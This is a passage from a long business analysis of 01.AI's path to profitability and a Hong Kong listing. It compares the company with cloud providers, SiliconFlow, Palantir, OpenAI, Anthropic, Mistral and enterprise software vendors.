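Lee told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Chinese start-ups could hardly raise a tenth of what OpenAI does, so it was more practical for them to build applications on the big companies' models. In July 2026 he said 01.AI's spending had fallen sharply over the past year.

The saving is much larger than the price of training one model, and Lee's estimate of $200–300 million a year for renting enough chips to compete is the better measure of it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* reports that 01.AI spent about $3 million (around RMB 21 million, perhaps a tenth of the current wage bill) training Yi-Lightning on 2,000 chips. But 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have cost about $60 million to buy, so the $3 million can cover only temporary use of the chips. A model developer also pays for failed experiments, researchers and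 chips reserved for the next attempt.

The effect on break-even is easy to calculate. If fixed costs are F, and a share m of each yuan of revenue is left after the costs of serving the client, the revenue needed to break even is

R = F ÷ m.

If 01.AI has fixed costs of RMB 200 million and a margin of 50%, close to Wenge's, it needs RMB 400 million of revenue to break even. If it also spent RMB 1.4 billion a year on chips for large-scale training, the low end of Lee's estimate, it would need RMB 3.2 billion, nearly 13 times its 2025 revenue. Dropping that training made profit achievable, though still difficult.

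It does not raise m, however. Each new client still needs engineers on site, data connections, testing and support, and 01.AI still pays for computing power to fine-tune models and to run any that it hosts. If these costs rise and the margin falls to 30%, break-even revenue goes up from RMB 400 million to RMB 667 million, more than the first-year revenue in the example. Wenge's accounts show the same problem. It trains its own models, but even if it had spent nothing on research in 2025, its profit before tax would have been only about RMB 20 million.

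Growth will also require more people. Lee expects orders to grow by at least 100% a year for several years, and told Bloomberg that the limit was now finding staff with the languages to work abroad, rather than demand. 01.AI's 2025 revenue was about RMB 1 million for each of its current employees. At that rate, the company would need 960 people, four times its present number, to reach revenue of RMB 1 billion. Eighty of the 200-odd employees at Lee's May speech were new, so the company is already paying many people who are still learning the work.

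### One profitable quarter

Lee promised staff that 01.AI would break even in "a certain quarter next year", meaning 2027. The two 虎嗅 commentaries and the summary above the speech put the goal in 2026, but the transcript is clear, and Lee also gave Bloomberg 2027 as the year in July.

A project company can fairly easily report one profitable quarter, because clients often accept finished work just before their budget year ends. For example, if 01.AI had costs of RMB 175 million every quarter and booked quarterly revenue of RMB 100, 120, 130 and 250 million, it would make RMB 75 million in the fourth quarter. It could then announce that it was profitable, despite having lost RMB 100 million over the year.

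虎嗅's June commentary suggests that by profit Lee means an adjusted figure that leaves out share-based pay. Wenge reported a 2025 loss of RMB 166 million under international accounting rules, and RMB 101 million after excluding share-based pay and listing costs. The gap between the standard and adjusted figures could be wide at 01.AI, because Lee announced 20 million new share options for 2026 and a significantly larger grant before the listing. The options require no cash from the company, but they leave the other shareholders owning a smaller part of it.

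### Money for the listing

01.AI wants to raise money privately before it sells shares to the public. Lee expects to complete this pre-IPO round around the time the company publishes its first annual results, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported, citing Bloomberg. He did not name a target amount or any investors. The company's last publicly known valuation was more than $1 billion, in 2023.

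Lee told Bloomberg that the financial figures for the planned 2027 Hong Kong listing were ready but that much work remained before the company could apply. The exchange's rules are a likely reason for the wait. Under Chapter 18C, which Wenge is also using, a technology company can list without a profit, but it needs three financial years of operation. 01.AI's third full year ends in December 2026. Companies already selling products also need revenue of at least HK$250 million in their latest audited year. 01.AI's RMB 250 million for 2025 is about a tenth above that, so a weak 2026 would be a problem for the listing as well as the share price.

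01.AI is unwinding its offshore holding structure before it lists. Chinese start-ups with foreign investors often have a parent company registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands. Unwinding the structure moves the shareholders into the Chinese company, which can then sell shares in Hong Kong directly, as Wenge planned to do. Investors who can't or won't move have to be bought out, so the process can use up cash as well as time.

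01.AI signed an investment agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district on 28 October 2026 and announced it two days later, TechNode reported. By 24 November the state news agency Xinhua was describing the company as headquartered in Hangzhou. Neither side has published the exact amount, the size of the stake or the valuation, and it is unclear whether the investment counts towards the pre-IPO round. If the investment of "several hundred million yuan" means RMB 300–400 million, it would pay 01.AI's staff for between one and two years.

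It is hard to judge how badly the company needed the money. In his May speech, Lee recalled that during the worst period, about 18 months earlier, a friend advised him to cut the staff to ten and live on the cash in the bank for more than a decade. If each person cost RMB 1 million a year, that implies the company had at least RMB 100 million. This estimate is very rough, and the company has since paid wages and earned revenue for two years.

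The terms of the investment may matter more than the amount. Private investors in Chinese start-ups often have the right to sell their shares back to the company if it fails to list by a certain date. Wenge's investors had such rights until June 2025. If Wenge had counted them as debt at the end of 2024, they would have added RMB 1.35 billion to its liabilities and turned its net assets of RMB 630 million into net liabilities of RMB 719 million. It is not publicly known whether Hangzhou or 01.AI's earlier investors hold similar rights. If they do, 01.AI could owe them money after a failed listing, when it would also have lost its best way of raising more.

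## Competition from cloud providers

According to Lee's published account of his March 2025 Bloomberg interview, Wanzhi added secure installation, fine-tuning, web search, document retrieval and tools for building agents to DeepSeek's models. Alibaba's cloud division already sold all five. Alibaba had also hired most of 01.AI's model trainers a few months earlier.

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The table shows what three Chinese and two American providers sold by the end of 2025. The last column lists versions that run in the client's own building. A data warehouse is a database for analysing records from many systems.

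| Provider | Hosted open-weight models | Fine-tuning | Agent builder | Data warehouse | On the client's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Model Studio | Model Studio, PAI | Model Studio | MaxCompute | Apsara Stack |
| Huawei Cloud | ModelArts Studio | ModelArts | Versatile | DWS | Huawei Cloud Stack |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | Ark | Ark | HiAgent, Coze | ByteHouse | veStack |
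| Amazon Web Services | Bedrock | Bedrock, SageMaker | Bedrock AgentCore | Redshift | Outposts |
| Microsoft Azure | Foundry | Foundry | Copilot Studio | Fabric | Azure Local |

The American providers matter because about half of 01.AI's business is abroad. Amazon began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 in September 2026 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October, according to the South China Morning Post. A foreign company that wants a Chinese model but not a Chinese supplier can therefore rent the model from Amazon.

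The cloud providers' versions for a client's own building come with conditions. Amazon's Outposts, for example, uses Amazon's equipment and needs a connection to an Amazon data centre, so a ministry that wants no outside connection can't use it. Apsara Stack and Huawei Cloud Stack are closer to what 01.AI installs.

### The price of running a model

Hosted open-weight models are cheap. Z.AI charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). At those prices, a company with 1,000 employees would pay $4,400 a year if each employee sent the model 100,000 tokens and received 10,000 on each of 220 working days.

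- Input: 22 billion tokens × $0.15 per million = $3,300
- Output: 2.2 billion tokens × $0.50 per million = $1,100
- Total for the year: $4,400, or about RMB 31,000

For a company with light use, renting a model from a cloud provider costs about $4,400 a year, roughly what 01.AI pays one engineer for seven days, going by the industry estimate of its wage bill. A single Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000, or nearly seven years of that rent, so a company with light use and no confidentiality problem is better off renting. But agents read far more text than a person would. Fifty times as many tokens would cost $220,000 a year, and at that volume owning the machines may be cheaper.

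Prices this low leave little for whoever serves the model. Vercel, an American company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June but accounted for less than 4% of spending, which implies a price per token at most about a tenth of the price of closed models. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that by August the open models' share of tokens had reached 56% and the average price per token across the gateway had fallen by 23.2%.

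Even a model's developer struggles to keep the business of hosting it. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported Epoch AI figures on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model whose weights Z.AI released in August. Twelve other companies were offering the model on OpenRouter the next day. Twenty days later there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.AI. Z.AI's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. 01.AI stopped offering public model access in September, which looks sensible because it had no advantage in that business.

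### How a cloud can undercut 01.AI

A cloud provider can give away software that leads clients to rent more computers. Suppose a client spends RMB 10 million a year on computing and storage, and the provider keeps RMB 3 million of that after its costs. If supporting an agent builder for this client costs RMB 500,000, the provider can include it free and still keep RMB 2.5 million. 01.AI would have to charge at least RMB 500,000 for the same tool to cover its costs.

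Large providers also spread the cost of writing the software over many more clients. Lee himself made this argument in 2025, saying ByteDance could justify spending so much on models because it had more customers, and more ways to earn money from them, than anyone else.

Chinese cloud providers have used this advantage before. In May 2024, the month 01.AI launched Yi-Large, ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at RMB 0.8 per million input tokens. Within days, Alibaba cut the input price of one of its Qwen models by 97%.

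This advantage is much weaker in private deployment. When the client owns the machines, the provider collects no monthly computing fees that could subsidise the software, so it has to charge for the software or the installation, as 01.AI does. Huawei is an exception because it also makes Ascend chips and servers and can earn its profit on those. This makes it potentially the most dangerous competitor of the five in 01.AI's main market. Selling hardware also gives Huawei a reason to help companies such as 01.AI, whose software makes Ascend easier to use.

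It is hard to tell how much the big cloud providers earn from open models. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) says he has not seen them break down usage by type of model. A smaller company's accounts are more informative.

### What SiliconFlow earns

SiliconFlow (硅基流动), founded in Beijing in August 2023, serves other developers' models and does little consulting. It had supported more than 170 models by June 2026, when it applied to list in Hong Kong. In the listing application, a consultancy hired by SiliconFlow ranks it fourth in China by tokens served in 2025, with 1.5% of the market, and first among suppliers not tied to one cloud or model developer.

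| Service in 2025 | Paying customers | Average revenue per customer | Total revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud access, billed mostly by the token | 716,012 | RMB 20 | RMB 14.3 million | −119.0% (both cloud services together) |
| Reserved cloud capacity | 49 | RMB 305,000 | RMB 15.0 million | −119.0% (both cloud services together) |
| Software on the client's own machines | 20 | RMB 1.3 million | RMB 26.1 million | 82.5% |

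SiliconFlow spent RMB 2.19 to provide its cloud services for every RMB 1 it earned from them. It also gave away computing worth RMB 54.2 million to attract users, which it booked as a marketing expense. Including that expense, it spent about RMB 4 for every RMB 1 of revenue.

Part of this loss comes from SiliconFlow being a new business. It rents its chips and has to pay for them even when they are idle. Its cloud margin had been −271.6% in 2024, and the number of tokens it served each day more than tripled between December 2025 and April 2026. Hosting can be profitable for an efficient operator, and the South China Morning Post puts DeepSeek's margin at 70% to 80%. But SiliconFlow's results suggest that competing with Alibaba on hosting is very risky for a small company.

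SiliconFlow's margin looks much better in its on-site business because the client supplies the chips. The company sells a standard package that needs little customisation. But the on-site margin fell from 92.4% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025, because new clients had more varied systems and SiliconFlow had to send more people to install the software.

That margin also excludes research costs. SiliconFlow made RMB 21.5 million of gross profit from on-site work, about a tenth of what it spent on research that year. It lost RMB 187 million, more than three times its revenue, even after excluding share-based pay and interest on investors' redemption rights.

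SiliconFlow's on-site clients paid about RMB 1.3 million each for software that runs models efficiently on their own chips. Lee says 01.AI's top-executive projects are priced in the tens of millions. The two companies' projects differ in size, but the gap suggests that model-serving software can account for only a small part of 01.AI's price. The rest must come from applications, data work and advice, which require more labour and probably earn a lower margin than the software. Wenge, which sells data and decision software, had a gross margin of 51%.

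SiliconFlow had not completed its listing by the start of November. China's securities regulator received its paperwork on 19 October, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股”* (2026).

### Where 01.AI has something the clouds lack

01.AI has no advantage over cloud providers in hosting. In January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee told 36Kr that the company owned no chips and trained its models on rented cloud computers (KrASIA). The price of any hosted service it sells therefore has to cover the cloud provider's profit as well as its own.

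A cloud provider's clients can fine-tune a model from a web page by uploading examples and choosing a base model. The provider supplies the computers and software but usually won't look for errors in the examples, such as an insurer's old claims decisions that were wrong. 01.AI's engineers can do that with the client's staff, so 01.AI has an advantage in preparing data unless the client already has a good data team.

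Cloud providers have the stronger position in agent tools. Their products already connect to their own databases, logins and security controls, and thousands of outside developers know how to use these products. Wanzhi can offer the same agent on different clouds and on private machines, which helps a group whose subsidiaries use different suppliers but does little for a company with everything on Alibaba Cloud.

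**Company data model.** Lee presents Wance as 01.AI's main distinction, but cloud providers are moving into this layer too. Alibaba Cloud documents its own ontology product, and Microsoft announced one for Fabric in November 2025. A cloud provider often already stores the client's tables in its warehouse, so its software can start with much of the data connected.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Microsoft also own applications that companies use for messages and meetings, namely DingTalk, Feishu and Teams. Boss AI needs records of those messages and meetings to build its promise ledger. ByteDance could add a similar ledger to Feishu without asking anyone for access, while 01.AI depends on the connections that Feishu makes available to outside software. This is a more serious threat to Boss AI than cheap hosting, because a chief executive may settle for an adequate feature in an application the staff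 already use.

01.AI's best answer to the cloud providers is that a company's important information is spread across several suppliers' systems. A group might use Alibaba's DingTalk at headquarters, Microsoft Teams abroad and a 15-year-old finance system in its factories. Alibaba has less reason than 01.AI to make Microsoft's records work well with its software. 01.AI's advantage is therefore greatest at companies with many suppliers' systems, and much smaller at those that have standardised on one supplier.

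01.AI's clearest advantage over the cloud providers is in changing how a customer's employees work. Its founder can get an hour with the customer's chief executive, and its team will then rebuild an approval process. Cloud salespeople usually deal with the IT department and leave this kind of work to consulting partners. Those partners can offer the same service as 01.AI, though, and some have far more staff.

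01.AI could become such a partner. The cloud provider would earn money from the computing, and 01.AI from the applications and its engineers' work. This would suit most of 01.AI's clients that don't need private machines, but the provider would then control the price of everything 01.AI's software runs on.

### Alibaba on several sides

Alibaba is an investor in 01.AI and competes with it for clients. It also develops one of the three base-model families 01.AI uses, and employs the people who used to train 01.AI's models. The size of Alibaba's stake and any rights attached to it are not public.

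In January 2025 Lee described plans for a closer relationship, in which Alibaba would train very large "teacher" models and 01.AI would use their output to train smaller, cheaper ones. 01.AI now benefits from Alibaba's research mainly through Qwen, which any competitor can also download.

Some evidence suggests that Alibaba doesn't dictate 01.AI's choices, despite its investment. 01.AI launched Wanzhi around DeepSeek's models rather than Alibaba's Qwen, and Lee told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had the most momentum of the Chinese developers he listed, including Alibaba. Wanzhi also supports chips from Huawei, one of Alibaba Cloud's main rivals. If Alibaba had full control, it would probably have preferred its own model and cloud.

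Alibaba has little reason to target 01.AI. Its cloud division had revenue of about RMB 118 billion in the year to March 2025, and 01.AI's 2025 revenue was about 0.2% of that. Restricting Qwen to hurt such a small competitor would drive away thousands of other users. 01.AI is more likely to be hurt by decisions Alibaba makes for other reasons, such as adding a free ontology to DingTalk or keeping its next large Qwen model closed.

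If 01.AI ever wanted its former trainers back, Alibaba could simply pay them more to stay.

Alibaba has made similar investments elsewhere. It led two of SiliconFlow's early funding rounds, according to 智东西's *中国最大独立Token工厂，启动港股IPO* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that Alibaba's 7.42% stake in SiliconFlow is the largest held by any institution. Chen Yingjie, a managing director in Alibaba's investment department, sits on the boards of both SiliconFlow and the model developer MiniMax. Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures, is also a SiliconFlow shareholder. Alibaba therefore profits if any of several suppliers succeeds and doesn't depend on 01.AI in particular.

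SiliconFlow still calls itself independent, by which it means that customers aren't confined to one cloud, type of chip, model or application, regardless of who owns its shares. 01.AI can reasonably claim the same technical independence. But a retailer that competes with Alibaba may care more about ownership. It would want to know whether Alibaba has a seat on 01.AI's board or can see its client list, and whether 01.AI earns a commission for recommending Alibaba Cloud. A prospectus should at least disclose whether Alibaba has a board seat.

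### Will the clouds send their own engineers?

A cloud provider can recover the cost of an engineer through computing revenue, because an engineer who gets an agent into daily use creates demand for computing that may last for years. If the engineer costs RMB 1 million a year and the provider keeps 30% of computing revenue, it breaks even when the work brings in about RMB 3.3 million of extra computing revenue a year. 01.AI doesn't earn that revenue, so it has to charge for the engineer directly.

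Some cloud providers have had specialist teams for business customers for years. In 2021, Huawei set up teams of researchers, engineers and salespeople that each served one industry, starting with fields such as coal mining. Amazon opened its Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023 so that its specialists could build applications with customers. American model developers now have deployment teams as well.

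SiliconFlow is a smaller and more recent example. In its June 2026 listing application, it says it plans to spend part of the proceeds on hiring salespeople and technical specialists for large on-site clients. Its margin fell in 2025, which shows that even limited on-site work can be costly.

Alibaba spent several years reducing its cloud division's low-margin project contracts because it preferred selling standard services, which suggests that cloud providers won't take every project. A provider used to serving thousands of customers with the same software has little interest in months of interviews about one company's approval rules. Cloud providers will most likely send engineers to the clients with the largest computing bills and leave the others to partners, but many of the clients with the largest bills are the large organisations 01.AI wants.

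01.AI's strongest counterargument is that big companies don't want to depend on one cloud. SiliconFlow makes the same argument to investors. Both companies benefit from making it, but the concern is real. In 2017 Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run applications for it on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon was its main rival. Many large companies also use more than one cloud, which helps them negotiate lower prices.

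Open weights already provide part of this freedom, because a client can move the same Qwen model from Alibaba's cloud to Huawei's. The ontology and agents are harder to move. A client that builds them in Wance avoids depending on a cloud provider but depends instead on 01.AI, a much smaller supplier that still loses money. 01.AI's neutrality is therefore worth paying for only if the client can take the ontology and agents to another supplier.

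## Competition with Palantir and other Western enterprise-AI vendors

Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003, and its early customers were mostly American intelligence agencies. It now sells slightly more to companies than to governments. 01.AI has adopted most of Palantir's method, including the ontology and the on-site engineers. Lee called 01.AI's business model "Palantir-like" in an early 2026 interview with Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times.

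### How Palantir sells its software

Foundry, Palantir's main product for companies, combines a client's data in an ontology. Gotham does similar work for armies and intelligence agencies. In 2023 Palantir added AIP, its AI platform, which connects language models to the ontology. If a storm closes a port, for example, a model in AIP can look up the orders on the delayed ships and propose sending stock from another warehouse. The ontology limits what the model may see and change.

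The Information noted after the second quarter of 2026 that Palantir doesn't develop its own large language models. Palantir generated $2.1 billion in cash from operations in the first half of the year and spent only $22 million on capital expenditures. This is good evidence for Lee's decision to stop training large models, because a company can evidently earn a great deal from software that runs on other developers' models, though 01.AI may not be able to do the same.

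In late 2023 Palantir began running "bootcamps", workshops of one to five days in which its engineers and the client's staff build a first application on the client's data. If the workshop goes well, the client pays for a pilot, which Palantir hopes will lead to a yearly contract. Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, gave four examples on the November earnings call, transcribed in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

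| Client | Pilot | Annual contract value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
| Sports company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home-appliance maker | $1 million | $3 million, then $15 million |
| Clothing company, after an "agent camp" | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

Palantir chose these examples and did not disclose how many pilots led to nothing. Still, the pilots cost roughly RMB 7–21 million, which overlaps with what Lee says 01.AI charges for a whole top-executive project.

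### The third quarter of 2026

Palantir's quarterly revenue grew 96% from a year earlier to $2.31 billion, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 66 times 01.AI's revenue for all of 2025, which was about $35 million.

| Revenue, with growth from a year earlier | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $984 million (+148%) | $184 million (+21%) |
| Governments | $953 million (+96%) | $192 million (+31%) |

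Palantir's operating profit was 47% of revenue. Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that, for the first time, Palantir earned more revenue from American companies than from the American government. But the value of newly signed contracts rose only 6%, to $2.9 billion, so revenue growth will probably slow unless signings pick up.

Palantir also publishes two figures for work it has signed but not yet delivered. The total remaining value of its contracts was $13.4 billion, including options and contracts that clients can end early. Clients were firmly committed to only $4.9 billion of that. 01.AI publishes one figure for its orders. If its contracts have similar exit clauses, clients could cancel a large part of that amount without breaching them.

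### The Airbus A350

Palantir's most famous commercial project is its work for Airbus. In 2015 Airbus needed to build its new A350 airliner faster. Each aircraft has about five million parts, and the hundreds of teams building it in four countries tracked production schedules, shift plans, parts deliveries and defects in separate systems. Palantir put this data on one platform, and A350 deliveries sped up by 33%, according to 虎嗅's July commentary.

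Palantir gives the same 33% in its own account of the project, so the figure comes from the seller. The baseline for the 33% is also unclear. Airbus delivered 14 A350s in 2015 and 49 in 2016, an increase of 250%. Production of any new aircraft speeds up as workers learn the job and suppliers catch up, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the software.

Airbus's next purchase from Palantir is stronger evidence that the software was useful. In 2017 Airbus launched Skywise, a data platform for airlines, with Palantir as its partner. It probably would not have offered the software to customers if it had found it useless on its own production line. 01.AI's nearest equivalent is the CP egg venture, which also has a named client and a physical outcome to measure, but has no results yet.

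### Point by point

| | Palantir | 01.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data model | Ontology, with detailed public documentation | Ontology in Wance, without public technical documentation |
| Language models | Other developers' closed and open models | DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM |
| Security record | US approval to handle secret military data | Private deployment; no comparable approval is publicly known |
| Contract size | 73 deals of at least $10 million in one quarter | Tens of millions of yuan for a top-executive project, by Lee's account |
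| Repeat sales | 165% net revenue retention | Not published |
| Staff | Nearly 4,000 at the end of 2024 | About 240 |
| Product development | Since 2003 | Since 2023; enterprise platform since March 2025 |
| Customers | 686 American companies, plus governments and foreign clients | Total not published |
| Countries | 84% of revenue from the United States | About half of business from China |

The contract figure comes from Fortune's report on the second quarter. Palantir's typical client spends less than its biggest deals suggest. Dividing third-quarter revenue from American companies by the number of those clients gives $1.4 million each for the quarter, or about RMB 41 million a year. 01.AI's large projects may well be similar in size. The two companies differ in how many clients they have and how long those clients stay.

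Retention of 165% means that a group of customers that paid $100 a year earlier now pays $165, even after subtracting those who left. Wenge's comparable figure was 140%, so a Chinese seller can grow this way, but 01.AI is too new to have much of a record.

Palantir's forecast revenue for 2026 is $8.53 billion, or about $1.4 million per employee even if it now has 6,000 employees. 01.AI's 2025 revenue was about $146,000 per current employee. Part of the difference is that American companies pay more for software. Most of it probably comes from reuse, because Palantir can sell the same platform to its 700th client with far less new work than it did for its tenth.

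That took Palantir a long time. In 2019, 16 years after its founding, it lost $580 million on revenue of $743 million, and it did not report a profitable quarter until the end of 2022. When 虎嗅 suggested in June that Palantir had had a difficult path, Lee replied that the company had simply started too early. He has a point, because its growth accelerated only after language models became good enough to use the data it had organised. 01.AI has had such models from the start, and AI also writes most of its code. 01.AI should need far fewer than 20 years, but it still has to learn from its own failed projects which parts of the product clients can share.

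Palantir's approach to models is becoming more like 01.AI's. Taylor said that the defence company L3Harris fine-tuned open models on its own data and, in less than 48 hours, had one that beat the leading closed model it had been using. Preliminary results showed 95% lower costs. Palantir markets this as "sovereign AI", meaning that the client controls the model and the data. 01.AI uses the same term for its work with governments, and its business has been based on fine-tuning open models since 2025. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called any particular fine-tuned model a commodity. He sees the lasting value in the process that keeps retraining models on data from the client's daily work.

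Palantir's examples use Nemotron, a family of open models from Nvidia. Palantir supplies the US military and is unlikely to promote DeepSeek, so 01.AI has an advantage with clients who want Chinese models. 01.AI can also serve some clients who want models from elsewhere. Lee told Bloomberg that the company is neutral about models and can support those of different countries, provided they are legal where it sells them (贝).

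### Only two companies, in two to three months

Lee claims that only 01.AI and Palantir can transform a company from the top within two to three months. Palantir can deliver enough in that time to win a contract, since the appliance maker in Taylor's example began a pilot and signed its first yearly contract in the same quarter. 01.AI has not published a dated example of its own.

However, a company with its first working system is still far from transformed. On 7 July Lee said that large traditional companies would need several more years to finish reorganising around AI, 澎湃新闻 reported. He also told Olcott that perhaps one company in a hundred is ready for this kind of change. The claim is reasonable if it means a useful application for one important decision, built with the chief executive's support, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the large consultancies can make the same claim in that sense.

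### The three applications Palantir lacks

According to 智东西, Lee said at the launch that three executive applications, Boss AI, Sales Champion AI and Investment Officer AI, clearly distinguish 01.AI from Palantir. This is true in the narrow sense that Palantir has no standard product that matches them. Palantir mainly sells a platform on which its engineers and the client build applications.

Palantir's clients, however, can have similar applications built. The appliance maker's contract covers sales, finance and supply-chain work. Sankar also described a system at the insurer AIG that automates the assessment of complex commercial risks. Like Investment Officer AI, it has to read documents from many sources, weigh the risks and prepare a decision that may cost a lot of money.

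Sankar would probably object to 01.AI's approach of designing software for particular executives. He argues that the basic unit of a business is the workflow, a chain of tasks across several people, and that AI companies wrongly focus on the individual office worker. This criticism only partly applies to Sales Champion AI, because it follows a deal through sales, legal, delivery and finance. It applies more to Boss AI, which can alert a chief executive to a late delivery without changing how the delivery team works.

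Ready-made applications are easier to explain in a half-hour meeting than a platform. They would be a substantial advantage if they also shortened installation. Lee told 钛媒体 that they greatly reduce the engineers' work, but he gave no figures.

### The countries Palantir does not serve

Lee also told 钛媒体 that American companies would rather send an engineer to a client like General Electric than to a smaller country, because the return is higher. Palantir's results support him, since its faster growth at home gives it little reason to work in languages such as Kazakh. Its American revenue grew 119% in a year, while its revenue outside the United States grew 26%. The American share of its total revenue rose from 77% in late 2025, according to Fortune, to 84% three quarters later.

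Much of Palantir's foreign revenue comes from US allies. Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes growth in foreign government revenue that quarter mainly to Britain. But Palantir also sells to the kind of Asian industrial group that 01.AI wants as a customer. South Korea's HD Hyundai is extending Palantir's software to its robotics and marine-services businesses, according to *Palantir Beats Q3 Estimates, Secures $10 Billion Army Contract*, a stock-news page. Palantir also has a joint venture with Dubai Holding in the Gulf, where 01.AI is looking for Arabic speakers.

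China is the most valuable country that Palantir does not serve. In its 2020 listing document, Palantir said it had chosen not to host its platforms there. Palantir's absence protects 01.AI at home from the company it imitates, but it also protects every other Chinese supplier, including Wenge and Alibaba.

Lee's prediction that 01.AI will face no very strong competitors in countries Palantir does not cover is the weakest part of his argument. OpenAI and Presight are already working with the government in Kazakhstan. Serbia may be a better test of the prediction, since Lee said 01.AI is building up its language capabilities in Serbian as well as Kazakh and English. Palantir's absence could also mean that a country has too little money or usable data to justify entering the market.

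### OpenAI and Anthropic send engineers too

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop leading closed models, used to leave installation to others but now have engineers who work with large clients. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents that gives them shared information about the business from the client's data warehouses, CRM and other systems. It is similar to 01.AI's Wanzhi and Wance products. In May OpenAI set up a separate company for deployment work with more than $4 billion from investors, and Anthropic, together with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment company, announced a services firm for mid-sized businesses.

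These companies have two advantages that 01.AI can't match. Their engineers learn about the next model early, and their models are better. For a difficult ten-step task, a more reliable model may be worth more than a more detailed ontology.

Closed models give clients less control, because a client can't copy them onto its own servers and the developer or its government can withdraw access. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported in July that American companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models while the Trump administration was blocking access to some of the best American tools. A foreign ministry has even more reason than an American company to worry about losing access. Shortly before the Axios report, Palantir's Alex Karp, who sells a competing product, complained on television that the labs charge too much and that chief executives get "no value" from the labs'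 business tools.

01.AI doesn't compete with either lab in China, because neither offers its models there. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A Chinese carmaker therefore can't buy from Anthropic even for its factories in Hungary and Thailand. Such a client would suit 01.AI well. 01.AI could serve the headquarters in Chinese and the factories with a model on local machines, and it wouldn't first have to overcome distrust of a Chinese supplier.

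### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral is the Western company most like 01.AI. It started in Paris in April 2023, a month before Lee founded 01.AI, and both companies began by releasing open-weight models. Mistral continued to train its own models, and in December 2025 it released the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It installs models on clients' machines and sends engineers to adapt them. Since March 2026 it has also sold Forge, a system for training models on a client's own data.

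Mistral has also become Europe's main supplier of sovereign AI. It signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, announced in January 2026, and is building its own data centres. By early 2026 its annualised revenue was more than $400 million, over ten times what 01.AI earned in 2025.

Mistral's success complicates Lee's argument that a start-up can't afford to train large models. Mistral could afford to because European investors and governments wanted an alternative to American suppliers. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led its €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. 01.AI wasn't in the same position, because Alibaba and DeepSeek already supplied that alternative in China. Mistral's decision to train large models and 01.AI's decision not to were therefore probably both right for their circumstances.

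When competing for a government contract, Mistral can promise to maintain its own model because it employs the people who made it, while 01.AI can only promise to adapt whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba releases next. But 01.AI can switch to the best available model, and the best Chinese open models have generally scored higher than Mistral's. In a 2026 interview with Capgemini, Lee presented open source as a third way to sovereign AI. Mistral, which doesn't have the disadvantage of being a Chinese company, makes nearly the same case.

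Distrust of American software helps Mistral more than 01.AI in Europe. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported that a Swiss army study had advised against using Palantir, partly because American authorities might get access to the data. A buyer with that worry is unlikely to feel safer with 01.AI, which is partly owned by the city of Hangzhou. The contest would be more open in Asia and Africa, although Mistral has also worked with Singapore's defence ministry and signed an agreement with Morocco's digital ministry.

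Cohere, based in Toronto, specialises in smaller models for private deployment. Its agent platform, North, runs on a client's own machines and needs as few as two GPUs, so Cohere competes with 01.AI for banks and insurers that want a small installation. Cohere has also released an Arabic model, so it could compete for Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf.

### The companies that already have the data

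Databricks and Snowflake store and analyse data for thousands of large businesses. Both now sell tools for building agents on that data, along with a layer of shared business definitions that performs some of the functions of an ontology. SAP, whose software runs the accounts and supply chains of many multinationals, offers agents in its own applications. So does Salesforce, the largest supplier of CRM software.

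Vendors such as Salesforce can sell AI to their existing customers without asking them to transform their businesses. A head of sales who already uses Salesforce can switch on an agent that flags neglected deals, without connecting new systems or bringing in a team of engineers. 01.AI's Sales Champion AI has to do clearly better than that to justify a separate project. It may do so if the warning signs are in the delivery team's plans and the finance system, since the CRM often doesn't include that data.

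The owner of a service that holds the data can also restrict outside software's access to it. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies' software from copying and storing large numbers of messages. If the owners of other messaging services did the same, Boss AI would have to search the messages through a connection the owner permitted, or do without them.

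01.AI is best protected from Western vendors where clients won't use an outside cloud. Databricks and Snowflake run mainly on the big public clouds, and SAP reserves its newest AI functions for cloud customers, so a state energy company that keeps everything on-site can't easily buy these products. Western vendors are also less of a threat in China because local suppliers such as Yonyou have much of the market, and Salesforce sells there through Alibaba.

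### The consultancies

Accenture has nearly 800,000 employees, more than 3,000 times as many as 01.AI. It announced in December 2025 that it would train 30,000 of them to work with Anthropic's models. PwC signed a multiyear deal to promote Palantir's software in Britain, as Mohanty and Panda (2025) reported for S&P Global. Such partnerships let a software company reach clients without hiring all the engineers itself, and they give consultancies software to install once they have written a client's strategy.

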